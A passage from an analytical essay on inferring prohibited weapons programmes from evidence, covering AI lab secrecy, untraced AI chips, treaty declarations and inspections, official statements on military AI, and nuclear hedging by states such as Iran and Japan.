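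Distrust can also lead an analyst to reject good evidence. The British report on the feasibility of a bomb reached Moscow in October 1941, but Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's police chief, suspected a trap because, as Holloway recounts, the information from his British spies seemed too good. An analyst who takes poor information as proof that a source knows nothing, and excellent information as proof that the source is a plant, can never believe any source.

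A simple precaution is to write down, before a search, what inspectors should find if the suspicion is correct and how likely they are to find it. If analysts expect chemical weapons at five of ten named sites and inspectors find none, the analysts should lower their estimate of the probability that the suspicion is correct. They should attribute the result to advance warning only if they have evidence that the state was warned.

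### Secrecy at AI laboratories

Leading AI developers hide most of what Flyorov would have looked for. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training computation or data, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some generative AI papers by six months to protect its commercial lead. When a company stops publishing a method, its rivals usually assume that the method works.

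Developers also have security reasons for secrecy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study, recommended keeping every copy of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) on a few closely monitored systems, letting fewer employees reach them and watching for insiders who might steal them. A company that followed this advice would have more guards, more restricted rooms and more staff who cannot discuss their work, so from outside it would look more like a secret weapons programme than it did before.

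Preventing misuse can be a good reason for secrecy too, as it was for the fission physicists. Weart recounts that Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon was suitable for a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and gave up on carbon, which delayed their work. An AI developer might similarly withhold a method for designing dangerous proteins. Withholding it would be evidence that the developer considered the method dangerous, but only weak evidence that the developer wanted to use it.

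A large AI developer's silence alone is little evidence either way, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Silence is more informative when the usual reasons, such as trade secrets or staff departures, do not explain it. It would be notable if a university group that gained nothing from trade secrets suddenly stopped publishing on drone swarms while its members kept their jobs and the university's other groups published as usual. It would be more notable if several groups in one country did so in the same month.

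It also matters whom a company keeps secrets from. A company can protect a method from competitors without hiding it from its own board, auditors or regulator, and without forbidding employees to report a crime. Baker and colleagues cite reporting that some AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers. A company might do this to avoid embarrassment over poor safety work, so it is not good evidence of a banned weapon. But it removes one of the few sources that could show what the company is doing, so an analyst should be less reassured by an absence of reports of wrongdoing.

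### The chips that nobody has traced

Outsiders who cannot see inside the laboratories can still try to count the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China and about 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners.

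Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The figure is their judgement of what more research would achieve, so it could easily be too high or too low.

This limit is not very reassuring. A million H100s would fill about five sites the size of Google's in Omaha. At the speed assumed earlier for the hypothetical company, they could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, roughly seven times as many as the largest known training run used.

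The true maximum is probably much lower, because reaching the limit would require one organisation to collect every untraced chip in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. In about three days, a site at the lower end of that range could exceed the draft superintelligence agreement's usual ceiling of 10²⁴ operations.

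The estimate limits how large a hidden cluster could be, but it gives almost no reason to believe that one exists. Epoch AI works from public information, and thousands of small firms, universities and resellers publish nothing about their chips. Even with no hidden cluster, analysts would expect to be unable to trace roughly a million chips. A hidden cluster of 50,000 might raise that to 1.05 million, and no available estimate is precise enough to detect the difference. As with Blix's missing bombs, the gap in the records is a reason to ask questions but does not show that a stockpile exists.

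Even careful governments have gaps of this kind. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) describes a way to use traces left in a reactor's graphite to estimate how much plutonium it has made, with an error of perhaps 2 percent. The American reactors at Hanford made about 76 tonnes, so an error of that size would be about 1.5 tonnes, enough for well over 100 bombs.

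### How a duty to declare changes the evidence

Today, an analyst who discovers an unlisted building full of chips in Norway or Brazil can conclude only that the owner wants privacy, and still has to work out what the chips are for.

Under an agreement with compulsory declarations, an analyst could establish a violation without proving purpose. The National Research Council explains that if states had agreed to declare all their nuclear weapons, a single undeclared one would be a violation unless the state promptly and satisfactorily explained it. Likewise, an undeclared cluster above the draft superintelligence agreement's size limit would be a breach even if it were used only to recommend films, so the analyst would have to prove only its existence and size.

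The duty would also make the remaining untraced chips more suspicious. Suppose a hidden project owns 50,000 of the million untraced chips, or 5 percent, and innocent owners hold the rest. If the innocent owners register 95 percent of their chips under the agreement, 47,500 of them remain untraced, and the project's share of untraced chips rises to just over half. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if inspectors also tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began.

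Some sites would still be undeclared for innocent reasons. The draft agreement requires an updated register only every 90 days, so a cluster that moved last month might lawfully be missing from it. The National Research Council recommends tagging every declared nuclear weapon so that inspectors could respond to this excuse by checking the tag instead of arguing about dates. Tags on chips could serve the same purpose.

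South Korea's case shows that a state can breach its safeguards obligations without having a weapons programme. In 2004 it disclosed that government scientists had enriched a tiny quantity of uranium in 2000 without declaring it. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the country to the Security Council. South Korea's later conduct was better evidence of its intentions than the breach was. It had reported the experiment itself and let inspectors investigate, and they found no sign that the work had continued.

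The drafters of an AI agreement would have to decide how to treat a refusal to admit inspectors. Baker and colleagues mention that the agreement could presume the refusing state is hiding a substantive violation, or it could define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. A presumption gives states a stronger reason to cooperate, but it would have condemned Iraq for weapons it did not have. Treating refusal as a separate violation would let other states penalise it without claiming to know what inspectors would have found. That seems the better rule, although a state with a serious secret might accept a small penalty to keep it.

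### Legitimate refusal and managed access

An innocent state may turn inspectors away to protect trade secrets or information about unrelated weapons, or because the inspectors might report to a foreign intelligence service. In many countries the law also protects private buildings from searches without a warrant. These reasons matter more in AI, because a developer's most valuable property may be a file that a visitor could copy in minutes. An inspection that leaked a model could spread the capability that the agreement was meant to control.

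Managed access lets inspectors answer their question while the host protects other secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a short-notice inspection may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical tests to whether certain banned substances are present. It may also let inspectors choose a sample of rooms at random instead of entering them all. If it still withholds access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way.

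This helps an analyst because it makes a refusal easier to interpret. The table compares the two kinds of request, again with invented figures.

| Request | Innocent states that refuse | Guilty states that refuse | Likelihood ratio of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted access | 60% | 90% | 1.5 |
| Managed access | 5% | 70% | 14 |

Most innocent states would refuse to let foreigners search a building and read whatever they liked, so such a refusal is weak evidence of a prohibited purpose. Far fewer would refuse a visit designed around their objections. Inspectors who want an informative answer should therefore make the narrowest request that would settle the question, as the IAEA did when it asked to see two sites in North Korea.

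A state's acceptance of managed access is somewhat less reassuring than its acceptance of unrestricted access. With these figures, 30 percent of guilty states would accept managed access, hoping that the covers and closed rooms would protect them, compared with 10 percent that would accept unrestricted access.

How well the method would work for AI depends on the rule being checked. To check a limit on the size of clusters, inspectors could count chips with the screens off, without seeing any code. To check a ban on one class of weapon, they would have to examine the training data or test the model, which are what the owner would most want to hide.

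## Reading military doctrine and leaders' statements

A government that will not let inspectors test its models may still publish its military strategy, and its leaders give speeches and interviews. Analysts can collect these statements cheaply and quote them without exposing a spy. But governments choose their words for effect, so an analyst has to ask whether a government with different plans would have said something different.

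### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that a government can make without expense or risk, whether or not it is true. A state with a secret weapons programme and a state without one will both say that their work is peaceful, so the likelihood ratio of a denial is close to 1. A costly signal is an action whose expense or political risk would deter a state that did not mean it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by spending money at the outset, for example on mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a commitment that domestic audiences will punish them for breaking.

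A defence minister gives up nothing by saying that the army will never let a machine choose its targets. The promise would be more believable if the minister put it into a law that courts could enforce, or paid to fit every armed drone with a lock that only a human operator could release.

Statements that are easy to make can still be informative if they harm the speaker. An official who admits to a banned test is more believable than one who denies it, because an innocent government rarely gains from a false confession. Saddam Hussein was a partial exception, since he wanted Iran to think he might have chemical weapons.

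The table grades five kinds of source. The grades are a judgement and do not come from a study.

| Source | What it costs to issue | What it is good evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Order with money and deadlines | Funds and staff that other work loses | What the organisation is about to do |
| Official doctrine | Time and training, since officers plan by it | How the armed forces expect to fight |
| Military journal article | Almost nothing | What some officers are debating |
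| Prepared speech | Some embarrassment if the leader reverses it | What the leader wants an audience to believe |
| Remark to the press | Almost nothing | What the speaker knows or wants to suggest |

The speaker's authority can change the grade given to a statement. JURIST's *The Supreme Leader's Word as Law* (2025) argues that a speech by Iran's supreme leader is binding state doctrine under the country's legal system. If so, such a speech deserves about as much weight as a written order in another country.

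### How leaders and intelligence agencies judge intentions

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) compares three explanations of how governments judge an adversary's long-term intentions. According to the "behaviour thesis", observers look at costly actions other than arms purchases, such as invading a country or joining a binding treaty. According to the "capabilities thesis", they look at the adversary's military strength. Yarhi-Milo's own "selective attention thesis" predicts that leaders will favour vivid information, especially impressions from personal meetings, and evidence that fits their existing beliefs, while intelligence agencies will favour what they are best at measuring, usually weapons.

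She tested these explanations on British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and on American views of the Soviet Union during President Carter's term and during President Reagan's second term. The study drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and on interviews with former officials. The selective attention explanation fitted the evidence best.

In September 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, believed Hitler would not break a promise made to him personally. Some cabinet colleagues thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence. Chamberlain changed his mind only when Germany invaded Czechoslovakia in March 1939. Britain's military chiefs counted German forces and estimated in April 1938 that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. The war began in September 1939, so both methods failed. But counting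 sometimes worked better. In November 1938 the British military attaché in Berlin predicted war in the autumn of 1939, because the German army would then be at its most efficient.

Even actions that required major sacrifices from the Soviet Union did not settle arguments about its intentions. The invasion of Afghanistan transformed Carter's view of those intentions, but his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, continued to think that the Soviet Union was merely opportunistic. Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev, partly through their meetings, but his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, saw the same Soviet concessions and did not change his mind.

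Yarhi-Milo also found a circular argument in American intelligence estimates. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to predict future Soviet forces, then used the predictions to infer Soviet intentions. An analyst of AI could make the same mistake by assuming that a company works on weapons, attributing its spare chips to that work, and then citing the chips as evidence of a weapons programme.

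The study did not test whether anyone judged the adversary correctly. It also left out public statements that make it hard for leaders to back down, and all three cases involve democracies judging dictatorships. It is therefore better evidence of what people notice than of what they should notice. An analyst who briefs a minister should still expect one memorable remark to make a stronger impression on the minister than a long procurement order.

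### Iran's ruling against nuclear weapons

In 2005 an Iranian official told the IAEA that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had issued a fatwa, or religious ruling, against the "production, stockpiling, and use" of nuclear weapons. Hot Air's *Did Iran’s supreme leader issue a fatwa* (2013) reproduces the statement. Iranian negotiators later cited the ruling as proof of peaceful intent, and in *Forget the Fatwa* (2013), Eisenstadt and Khalaji expected them to present it again as a confidence-building measure.

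Nobody has produced a clear text of the fatwa against nuclear weapons attributed to Khamenei. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary concluded that there was no such fatwa. Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based abroad, examined a message from Khamenei that supporters cite as the ruling. In it, he called the use of nuclear weapons forbidden but described their production and stockpiling only as a danger. A state could build a bomb without breaking a ban on using one. The lack of a text does not settle whether the fatwa exists, because Shia tradition gives spoken rulings the same weight as written ones. But Mehdi Khalaji, a specialist on Shia politics, told GBH's *Iran's Nuclear Fatwa* (2012) that a fatwa is "changeable by nature".

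Khamenei's ruling against nuclear weapons should have made only a small difference to an analyst's estimate. Suppose the analyst thought there was a 30 percent chance that Iran was planning to build a bomb. If 95 percent of governments without such a plan would announce a ruling like this, and 80 percent of governments with one would do so as a cover, the announcement lowers the probability to about 27 percent. Khamenei would have lost some religious credibility by openly reversing himself, but a secret programme would not have required an open reversal.

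American and Israeli forces killed Khamenei in early 2026. The National's *Did Ali Khamenei's nuclear fatwa die with him?* (2026) argued that the fatwa's authority depended on whether his son and successor, Mojtaba, reaffirmed it. In November an Iranian general, Mohammad Jafar Asadi, said that religious rulings on the bomb could change with circumstances but that he had no authority to issue such rulings, according to Vetogate's *مسؤول عسكري إيراني يلمح إلى إمكانية تغيُّر فتوى صناعة السلاح النووي* (2026). His remark changed no policy, but it showed that a senior officer felt free to discuss the subject.

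The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, spoke with more authority when he said in an interview broadcast on 7 December that the fatwa no longer existed. Akila News (2026) reports that he also said a deal with Washington could still ensure that Iran never developed a nuclear weapon. Dropping the fatwa is stronger evidence of Iran's intentions than announcing it was, because a government that only wanted to look peaceful would have kept repeating it. But a government may also drop a promise so that it can offer it again in negotiations.

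Isfahani (2026), in *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits*, had already set out three ways to read such talk: as bluster, as a bargaining chip, or as a change of policy that Iran was introducing in stages. Isfahani, who works for an Iranian opposition group and wants the government destroyed, chose the third. An analyst can use the list without accepting that choice, because each reading implies different actions. Bluster should lead to no new orders. A bargaining chip should reappear as an offer in talks, and a real change of policy should eventually show up in budgets, transfers of scientists and work on warheads.

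A state's actions can contradict its statements. Isfahani writes that, days before the 2026 war, Iran reaffirmed a 2,000-kilometre limit on the range of its missiles. On 20 March it fired two missiles towards the base at Diego Garcia, about 4,000 kilometres away, although it denied the launch. Analysts who had relied on the declared limit would have underestimated the range by about half.

### Salehi's car parts

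In February 2024 a television interviewer asked Ali Akbar Salehi, Iran's former atomic energy chief, whether the country could produce a nuclear bomb. Salehi replied that Iran had crossed all the thresholds of nuclear science and technology. He compared the task to making a car, which needs a chassis, an engine, a steering wheel and a gearbox, and said Iran had made parts but each served its own purpose.

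The remark changed as other people repeated it. MEMRI's *Former Iranian Nuclear Chief Ali-Akbar Salehi* (2024) printed the interviewer's questions, which show that Salehi twice avoided a plain yes or no. Its headline added that the thresholds were those "necessary for producing a nuclear bomb", words absent from the answer it quoted. In MEMRI's translation, Salehi says that Iran has built both the gearbox and the engine. Fox News' *Iran's nuclear activities raise concerns* quoted a version in which he says yes to the gearbox but gives no clear answer about the engine. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, then complained that an unnamed senior official had said "we have everything, it's disassembled", according to a report carried by Nordot. This was a fair summary of what many listeners heard, but quoting it as Salehi's own words would present a hint as an explicit admission.

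Interpretations differed just as much. *Former Iranian Official Hints at Nuclear Weapons Program* (2024), from the Washington research group FDD, took Salehi to be suggesting that Iran maintained a weapons programme. Levite and Dalton took him to be describing capabilities that Iran could use if its leaders decided to build a bomb. Their reading fits the question better, since he had been asked about capability.

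Salehi was well placed to know. *Has Iran Become a De Facto Nuclear State?* (Cohen, 2024) described him as possibly Iran's highest-ranking official with expertise and standing in both nuclear science and diplomacy. But he had left the atomic energy agency in 2021, and inspectors' measurements of Iran's enriched uranium were better evidence of its progress than his interview. The interview should therefore have raised an analyst's estimate of Iran's capability a little, mainly for the parts of a weapon that inspectors could not measure.

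Public remarks about a bomb by Iran's former nuclear chief should have had almost no effect on the estimate of whether Iran had decided to build one. A government that had secretly decided to do so would have reason to keep him off the subject, while one that wanted to deter an attack and keep the option open would have reason to let him talk.

The ruling and the interview do not contradict each other, because the ruling concerned intention and the interview concerned capability. Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, addressed both when he said that Iran could build nuclear weapons but did not intend to.

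An analyst can also give rhetoric too much weight by scoring it alongside measurements. An edition of the Institute for Science and International Security's *The Iran Threat Geiger Counter* gave Iran 29 points for hostile rhetoric, 30 for how quickly it could make material for a bomb, and only 20 for hostile actions. Rhetoric may belong in a general measure of threat, but Iran could have lowered this score by telling its officials to use less hostile language.

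### Chinese and American writing on military AI

China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. In October 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. Army textbooks and journals discuss "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI is part of command, weapons and supply. Some of their writers foresee a battlefield "singularity", the point at which machines make decisions faster than human commanders can follow.

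An article of this kind shows that an officer could publish the idea. The article may be a proposal, a warning or a prediction of what the United States will do. Outsiders cannot easily check whether commanders have adopted the idea, because the army's current operational rules are secret. Translation can also make the writing sound more sinister than it is. The Chinese word translated as "intelligentized" is an ordinary one that manufacturers also use for smart household appliances.

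The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued three memoranda on 9 January 2026. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) distinguishes them from the speech and press release that followed. In the main memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, the Department of War (2026) directed the armed forces to become "AI-first". It set up seven projects, including one on new ways of fighting with AI and one on AI agents, and required monthly progress reports and demonstrations within six months. A main criterion for buying new commercial models is that they can be deployed within 30 days of their public release. The memorandum names funding sources but gives no total.

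US military doctrine and leaders' statements are strong evidence that the United States wants military AI, which is lawful and common. Whether it would break a particular ban is a separate question. Suppose a treaty banned weapons that attack people without human approval. Large militaries that would obey it probably announce ambitious AI plans about as often as those that would break it, so an announcement, like a military customer, has a likelihood ratio close to 1. An order to field such a weapon by a certain date would be far stronger evidence. If 1 percent of the militaries that would obey the treaty and 20 percent of those that would break it had issued such an order, the ratio would be 20.

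Two passages in the memorandum could alarm a hostile reader, but neither shows an intention to remove human approval. One project covers "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Software that supports a decision may still leave a person to make it. The memorandum also says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which shows a high tolerance for unreliable AI.

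The memorandum also requires the department's contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use", which removes suppliers' own limits on military work. The clause would not cover a weapon that a treaty made unlawful, so it is poor evidence of an intention to break the law. Another provision lets a new board waive requirements that are not in statute. The board could therefore waive the rules on human judgement in the department's directive on autonomous weapons, which is a policy. Such a waiver would be much stronger evidence than anything in the memorandum itself.

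### The summit accounts of autumn 2026

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Outsiders can eventually check a promise like this by asking whether officials have used the channel.

The accounts of the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, are harder to use. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries a Reuters report of a television interview with the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He first said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that neither side should launch a "major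 military operation" without human involvement. The first version would cover a drone's choice of a single target, while the narrower versions might allow a drone to choose targets by itself once a commander had approved the operation.

Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reported that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". "Control" is a stronger word than "involvement", because a soldier watching a screen may be involved but unable to stop an attack. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) called them "minimum guardrails". Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included the agreement on military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military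 AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

By the standard in the table, Bessent's account should barely change an estimate of whether either country would field a banned weapon, because it is a remark to the press from an official who does not command the armed forces. In November 2024, the White House stated in writing that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement was also easy to make, but it covered one type of weapon and one decision, so a later order could clearly contradict it.

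American vocabulary can also mislead analysts. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". When Bessent said "SI", he meant AI in general. An analyst searching official statements for signs of work banned by the draft superintelligence agreement would now find the term applied to ordinary software.

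### Other motives, and the case for reading doctrine

Speakers often address audiences other than foreign analysts. An officer who wants money for drones has reason to describe the enemy's drones as excellent. A preacher who calls for a nuclear weapon may be trying to rally a domestic crowd, and a government may exaggerate its AI to deter an attack.

Company executives who promise superintelligence may be addressing investors and recruits. Such a promise would sound like an admission of prohibited work under the draft agreement, but a firm with few chips can make it as easily as one with hundreds of thousands. A claim in a share prospectus deserves more weight than one in a podcast, because investors can sue if the prospectus is false.

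Despite these motives, published doctrine still has some value as evidence. An army uses its doctrine to teach its officers, so false doctrine would confuse its own forces as well as its rivals. Doctrine also affects what armies buy. The thousands of AI-related requests that the Chinese army published in 2023 and 2024 fit the ambitions in its white paper. The American memorandum gives commanders a financial reason to comply, since exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review.

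Analysts can test a doctrine by checking for its consequences. An American memorandum set a deadline of early July 2026 for putting "any lawful use" into AI contracts, so contracts signed since then should contain the phrase. If they do, the memorandum's other instructions deserve more weight. JISS, an Israeli research institute, recommends that every assessment of intent state which observable commitments support it and what evidence would disprove it.

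The test works less well for prohibited weapons, because a government planning to break a ban would probably leave the plan out of its published doctrine. The American memorandum has a classified annex, and other armies keep similar papers. Such annexes are normal, so they are weak evidence of a violation. But because they exist, a public strategy that does not mention a banned weapon offers little reassurance.

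## Recognising a capability kept as an option

A government can assemble the materials, people and plans for a banned weapon and put off deciding whether to make it. A classified annex may then contain no order to build the weapon because nobody has given one. An analyst who answers only yes or no to whether the programme is for a weapon will mislead readers, either by implying that the leaders have decided to build it or by leaving out how quickly they could decide and act.

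### From hedging to the threshold

In 1972, the political scientist George Quester wrote that a country with a fully developed nuclear industry might wait "just short" of having weapons, and that much would depend on how it waited (quoted in *Iran's Nuclear Programme*, 2014). Levite, in *Never Say Never Again* (2002), named this kind of waiting "hedging" and defined it as keeping, or at least appearing to keep, a workable option to acquire nuclear weapons with the country's own technology within several weeks to a few years. Levite saw hedging as part of the reason so few states had acquired nuclear weapons, when forecasters in the 1960s had feared that dozens would. Many governments had neither pursued a bomb to the end nor given up the possibility.

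The words "appearing to keep" mean that a government can hedge partly by bluffing. Levite thought hedging appealed to states mainly because they could use it to deter rivals without building a bomb and to gain leverage, particularly over the United States. Both effects depend on what other governments believe, so a hedging state has a reason to exaggerate how close it is to a bomb.

*Iran's Nuclear Programme* shortened the definition of hedging to "nuclear latency with intent". Latency is weapons-relevant capability that arises from other work, so a state can acquire it innocently, whereas hedging is always deliberate. Two states with identical plants could therefore belong in different categories because of what their leaders want. Carlson tries to make the difference easier to observe by looking at how long a state would need to build a weapon. A latent state would need some years, and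 a hedger would need less time because it has also started work on warheads and missiles. But Carlson concedes that outsiders may not detect that work, and that the only visible sign of hedging may be an enrichment or plutonium programme with no clear civil justification.

In July 2026 Levite and Dalton added a third category, the threshold state, which could have its first nuclear explosive device about three to six months after deciding to build one. They treat threshold status as the most advanced form of hedging and reserve "latency" for capability that a state has built up unintentionally. Carlson allows latency to be deliberate, so describing a state's capability as latent can clear the state of suspicion under Levite and Dalton's definition but not under Carlson's. The table gives Levite and Dalton's rough scale.

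| Stage | Time to a weapon | What the state has |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | More than 2 years | General technical capacity, not directed at weapons |
| Hedging | More than 6 months | A deliberate option that it can still reverse |
| Threshold | 3 to 6 months | Programmes for fissile material, basic warhead work and delivery |
| Device nearly ready | Weeks | Separate components for a crude first weapon |
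| Weapons almost ready | Hours to days | Finished cores and explosive packages, kept apart |
| Deliverable weapons | None | Warheads on missiles or aircraft |

Japan does not fit this scale. It could probably build a weapon within months, which would place it near the threshold, but there is no public evidence of active plans, which would make it latent and more than two years away. On this scale, capability and intention rise together, but in Japan they have not, so an analyst should estimate them separately.

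### Five attributes, of which inspectors measure one

Levite and Dalton list five things that a state needs in order to reach the threshold, though it may develop them at different speeds:

1. **fissile material**, the enriched uranium or plutonium for the core;
2. **weaponisation and system integration**, the people, knowledge and facilities to design and build a warhead around it;
3. **delivery vehicles** that can carry the warhead;
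4. **militarisation**, the command procedures, training and security that let armed forces use the weapon;
5. **policy and strategy**, a plan for finishing a weapon quickly, holding back in the meantime and using the option for political ends.

Most estimates measure only fissile material, usually as the time a state would need to make enough for one bomb. The IAEA puts that amount at 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Material is the easiest attribute to count and the only one the agency routinely monitors. But a state with plenty of uranium may still lack a working warhead, and uranium may be all that a state needs if it already has a warhead design and missiles.

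Preparations for a nuclear test, and even a test itself, are an unreliable guide to how close a state is to building weapons. In 1977 South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert before it had produced any highly enriched uranium. The Soviet Union and the United States discovered the site and pressed South Africa not to test, but it went on to build a handful of weapons in secret. India exploded a device in 1974 but probably did not start making weapons until the late 1980s or early 1990s. Brazil dug two test shafts, never used them and sealed one in 1990.

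Estimates also depend on who makes them. Iraqi scientists promised Saddam Hussein a pace of progress that was technically impossible, so a spy who reported their promises accurately would have misled his own government. Foreign experts usually come from states that already have nuclear weapons. Levite and Dalton warn that such experts may apply their own countries' decades-old standards of caution and reliability to a state willing to accept a cruder bomb.

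### Reasons to stop, and how many states did

Several reasons for stopping at the threshold concern a government's public and its allies. Stopping there satisfies supporters of a bomb without provoking its opponents, and leaves leaders free to advance or retreat later. It is also arguably lawful, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty is vague about where manufacture begins. A government can also use its position to win concessions from other states. In the 1950s, Sweden's interest in nuclear weapons helped it obtain civil nuclear cooperation and a tacit promise of American protection. Italy drew American attention to a joint weapons project with France and Germany, and eventually received a part in NATO's nuclear sharing instead.

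A state may also stay at the threshold to deter its enemies. It can threaten to build a bomb if anyone attacks it, or if a rival builds one first, as Saudi leaders have said they would if Iran did. It can also carry out lower-level attacks of its own, hoping the same threat will make its victims afraid to retaliate. Levite and Dalton call this "offensive sanctuarization" and see it in Iran's behaviour.

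These motives should lead states to behave differently. A state that wants something in return for its restraint has to let the other party know what it could build, while one that is only pausing on the way to a bomb would gain more from silence. An analyst can look for this difference, although Levite and Dalton expect a government to have several motives at once and to change them over time.

Most states that came close to being able to build nuclear weapons did not build them. According to Levite and Dalton, some thirty states explored nuclear weapons or a threshold capability between the 1950s and the 1980s. India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea went on to build weapons, and Israel is widely assumed to have them. Even if the thirty include Britain, France and China, only about a quarter acquired weapons.

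That quarter is a better starting point than assuming that every hedger will build a weapon, but it doesn't show that hedging is harmless. Many of the states that turned back did so because of outside pressure or American promises of protection. South Korea abandoned its weapons effort in the 1970s after the United States threatened to withdraw its protection. Other governments decided the option's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, or met opposition at home. More of these programmes might have succeeded if foreign governments had ignored them because most never produce a weapon. Levite and Dalton doubt that the old restraints will last, because several American allies now have less confidence in American protection.

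### Narang's three kinds of hedger

*Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang, 2017) shifted the question from why states want nuclear weapons to how they pursue them, and counted hedging as one of four strategies. Narang's later book, *Seeking the Bomb*, divides hedging into three kinds according to a state's circumstances. The table draws on two reviews of that book, *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw, 2022) and *Seeking The Bomb* (Switzer, 2024). Its examples of technical hedgers come from MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*.

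| Kind | Circumstances | What outsiders can observe | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical hedger | No acute threat | Nuclear power or research facilities, and nothing closer to a weapon | Argentina, Brazil |
| Insurance hedger | Acute threat, but a great power has promised protection | Steps that shorten the time to a weapon, and statements that tie restraint to the ally's promise | Japan, West Germany |
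| Hard hedger | Acute threat, no such promise and no agreement at home on building a bomb | Advanced work alongside political division over whether to finish it | Sweden, Switzerland |

An analyst can use the scheme to decide which change to watch for. An insurance hedger becomes more dangerous when it loses faith in its protector. For a hard hedger, the warning sign is that the domestic debate is settled in favour of a bomb. The state then moves to active pursuit, and Narang expects most future states in that position to do so in secret. According to Switzer, ten states have tried to build a bomb secretly, and Narang found that only South Africa succeeded.

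Switzer argues that the theory is circular because it starts by asking whether a state faces a threat, when fear of hostile neighbours is what leads a state to consider the bomb. He adds that a signed treaty matters less than whether the protected state trusts it. This is also a practical problem, because outsiders who can read the treaty still cannot observe that trust.

Shaw's objection matters more for weighing evidence. Narang studied only states that had considered nuclear weapons, so the book cannot show how often other states look the same. The description of a technical hedger would fit many countries that have a nuclear power station and no interest in a bomb. Carlson counted ten states without nuclear weapons, including Australia, Belgium and the Netherlands, that had shown they could enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Anyone who took the equipment as proof of hedging would have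 to suspect all ten.

### Japan, Taiwan and Iran

Japan has built most of what a nuclear weapons programme would need, but not a weapon. It can enrich uranium and separate plutonium, and it has a solid-fuel space rocket that engineers might adapt into a long-range missile. *Iran's Nuclear Programme* describes two official studies of the weapons option, a secret one after China acquired nuclear weapons in the mid-1960s and one by Japan's defence agency in 1995, during the crisis over North Korea. Both recommended relying on American protection.

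Japan's official policy is not to possess, produce or import nuclear weapons, but some of its politicians have left the option open. Satoshi Morimoto, a defence minister in 2012, called Japan's civilian nuclear programme a "latent deterrent". Shaw dates this to his time in office, but Carlson dates similar remarks to before his appointment, which would make them weaker evidence of government policy. Narang argues that such hints are meant for Washington. Japanese leaders make them when the region becomes less stable, and the United States responds by reaffirming its promise to protect Japan.

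Outsiders interpret this record differently. Levite in 2002 called Japan the clearest example of hedging to date. IRSEM, a French defence research institute, judges that Japan cultivates its latency and uses it as a diplomatic lever. A milder reading is that officials have kept the legal barriers to a bomb low enough to remove but have not adopted hedging as a national strategy. Carlson rejects the common claim that Japan is "just a screwdriver turn away" from a bomb, because the phrase ignores the missing warhead work and the country's long commitment against nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) noted that Japan and South Korea were meeting their treaty obligations, but that their technical abilities and dangerous neighbourhood still prompted regular speculation about a bomb.

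The hints and the equipment are good evidence that Japan values the option, but poor evidence that it intends to act on it. Secret work on a warhead would be much harder to explain as a message to Washington, because Washington would not be meant to know about it.

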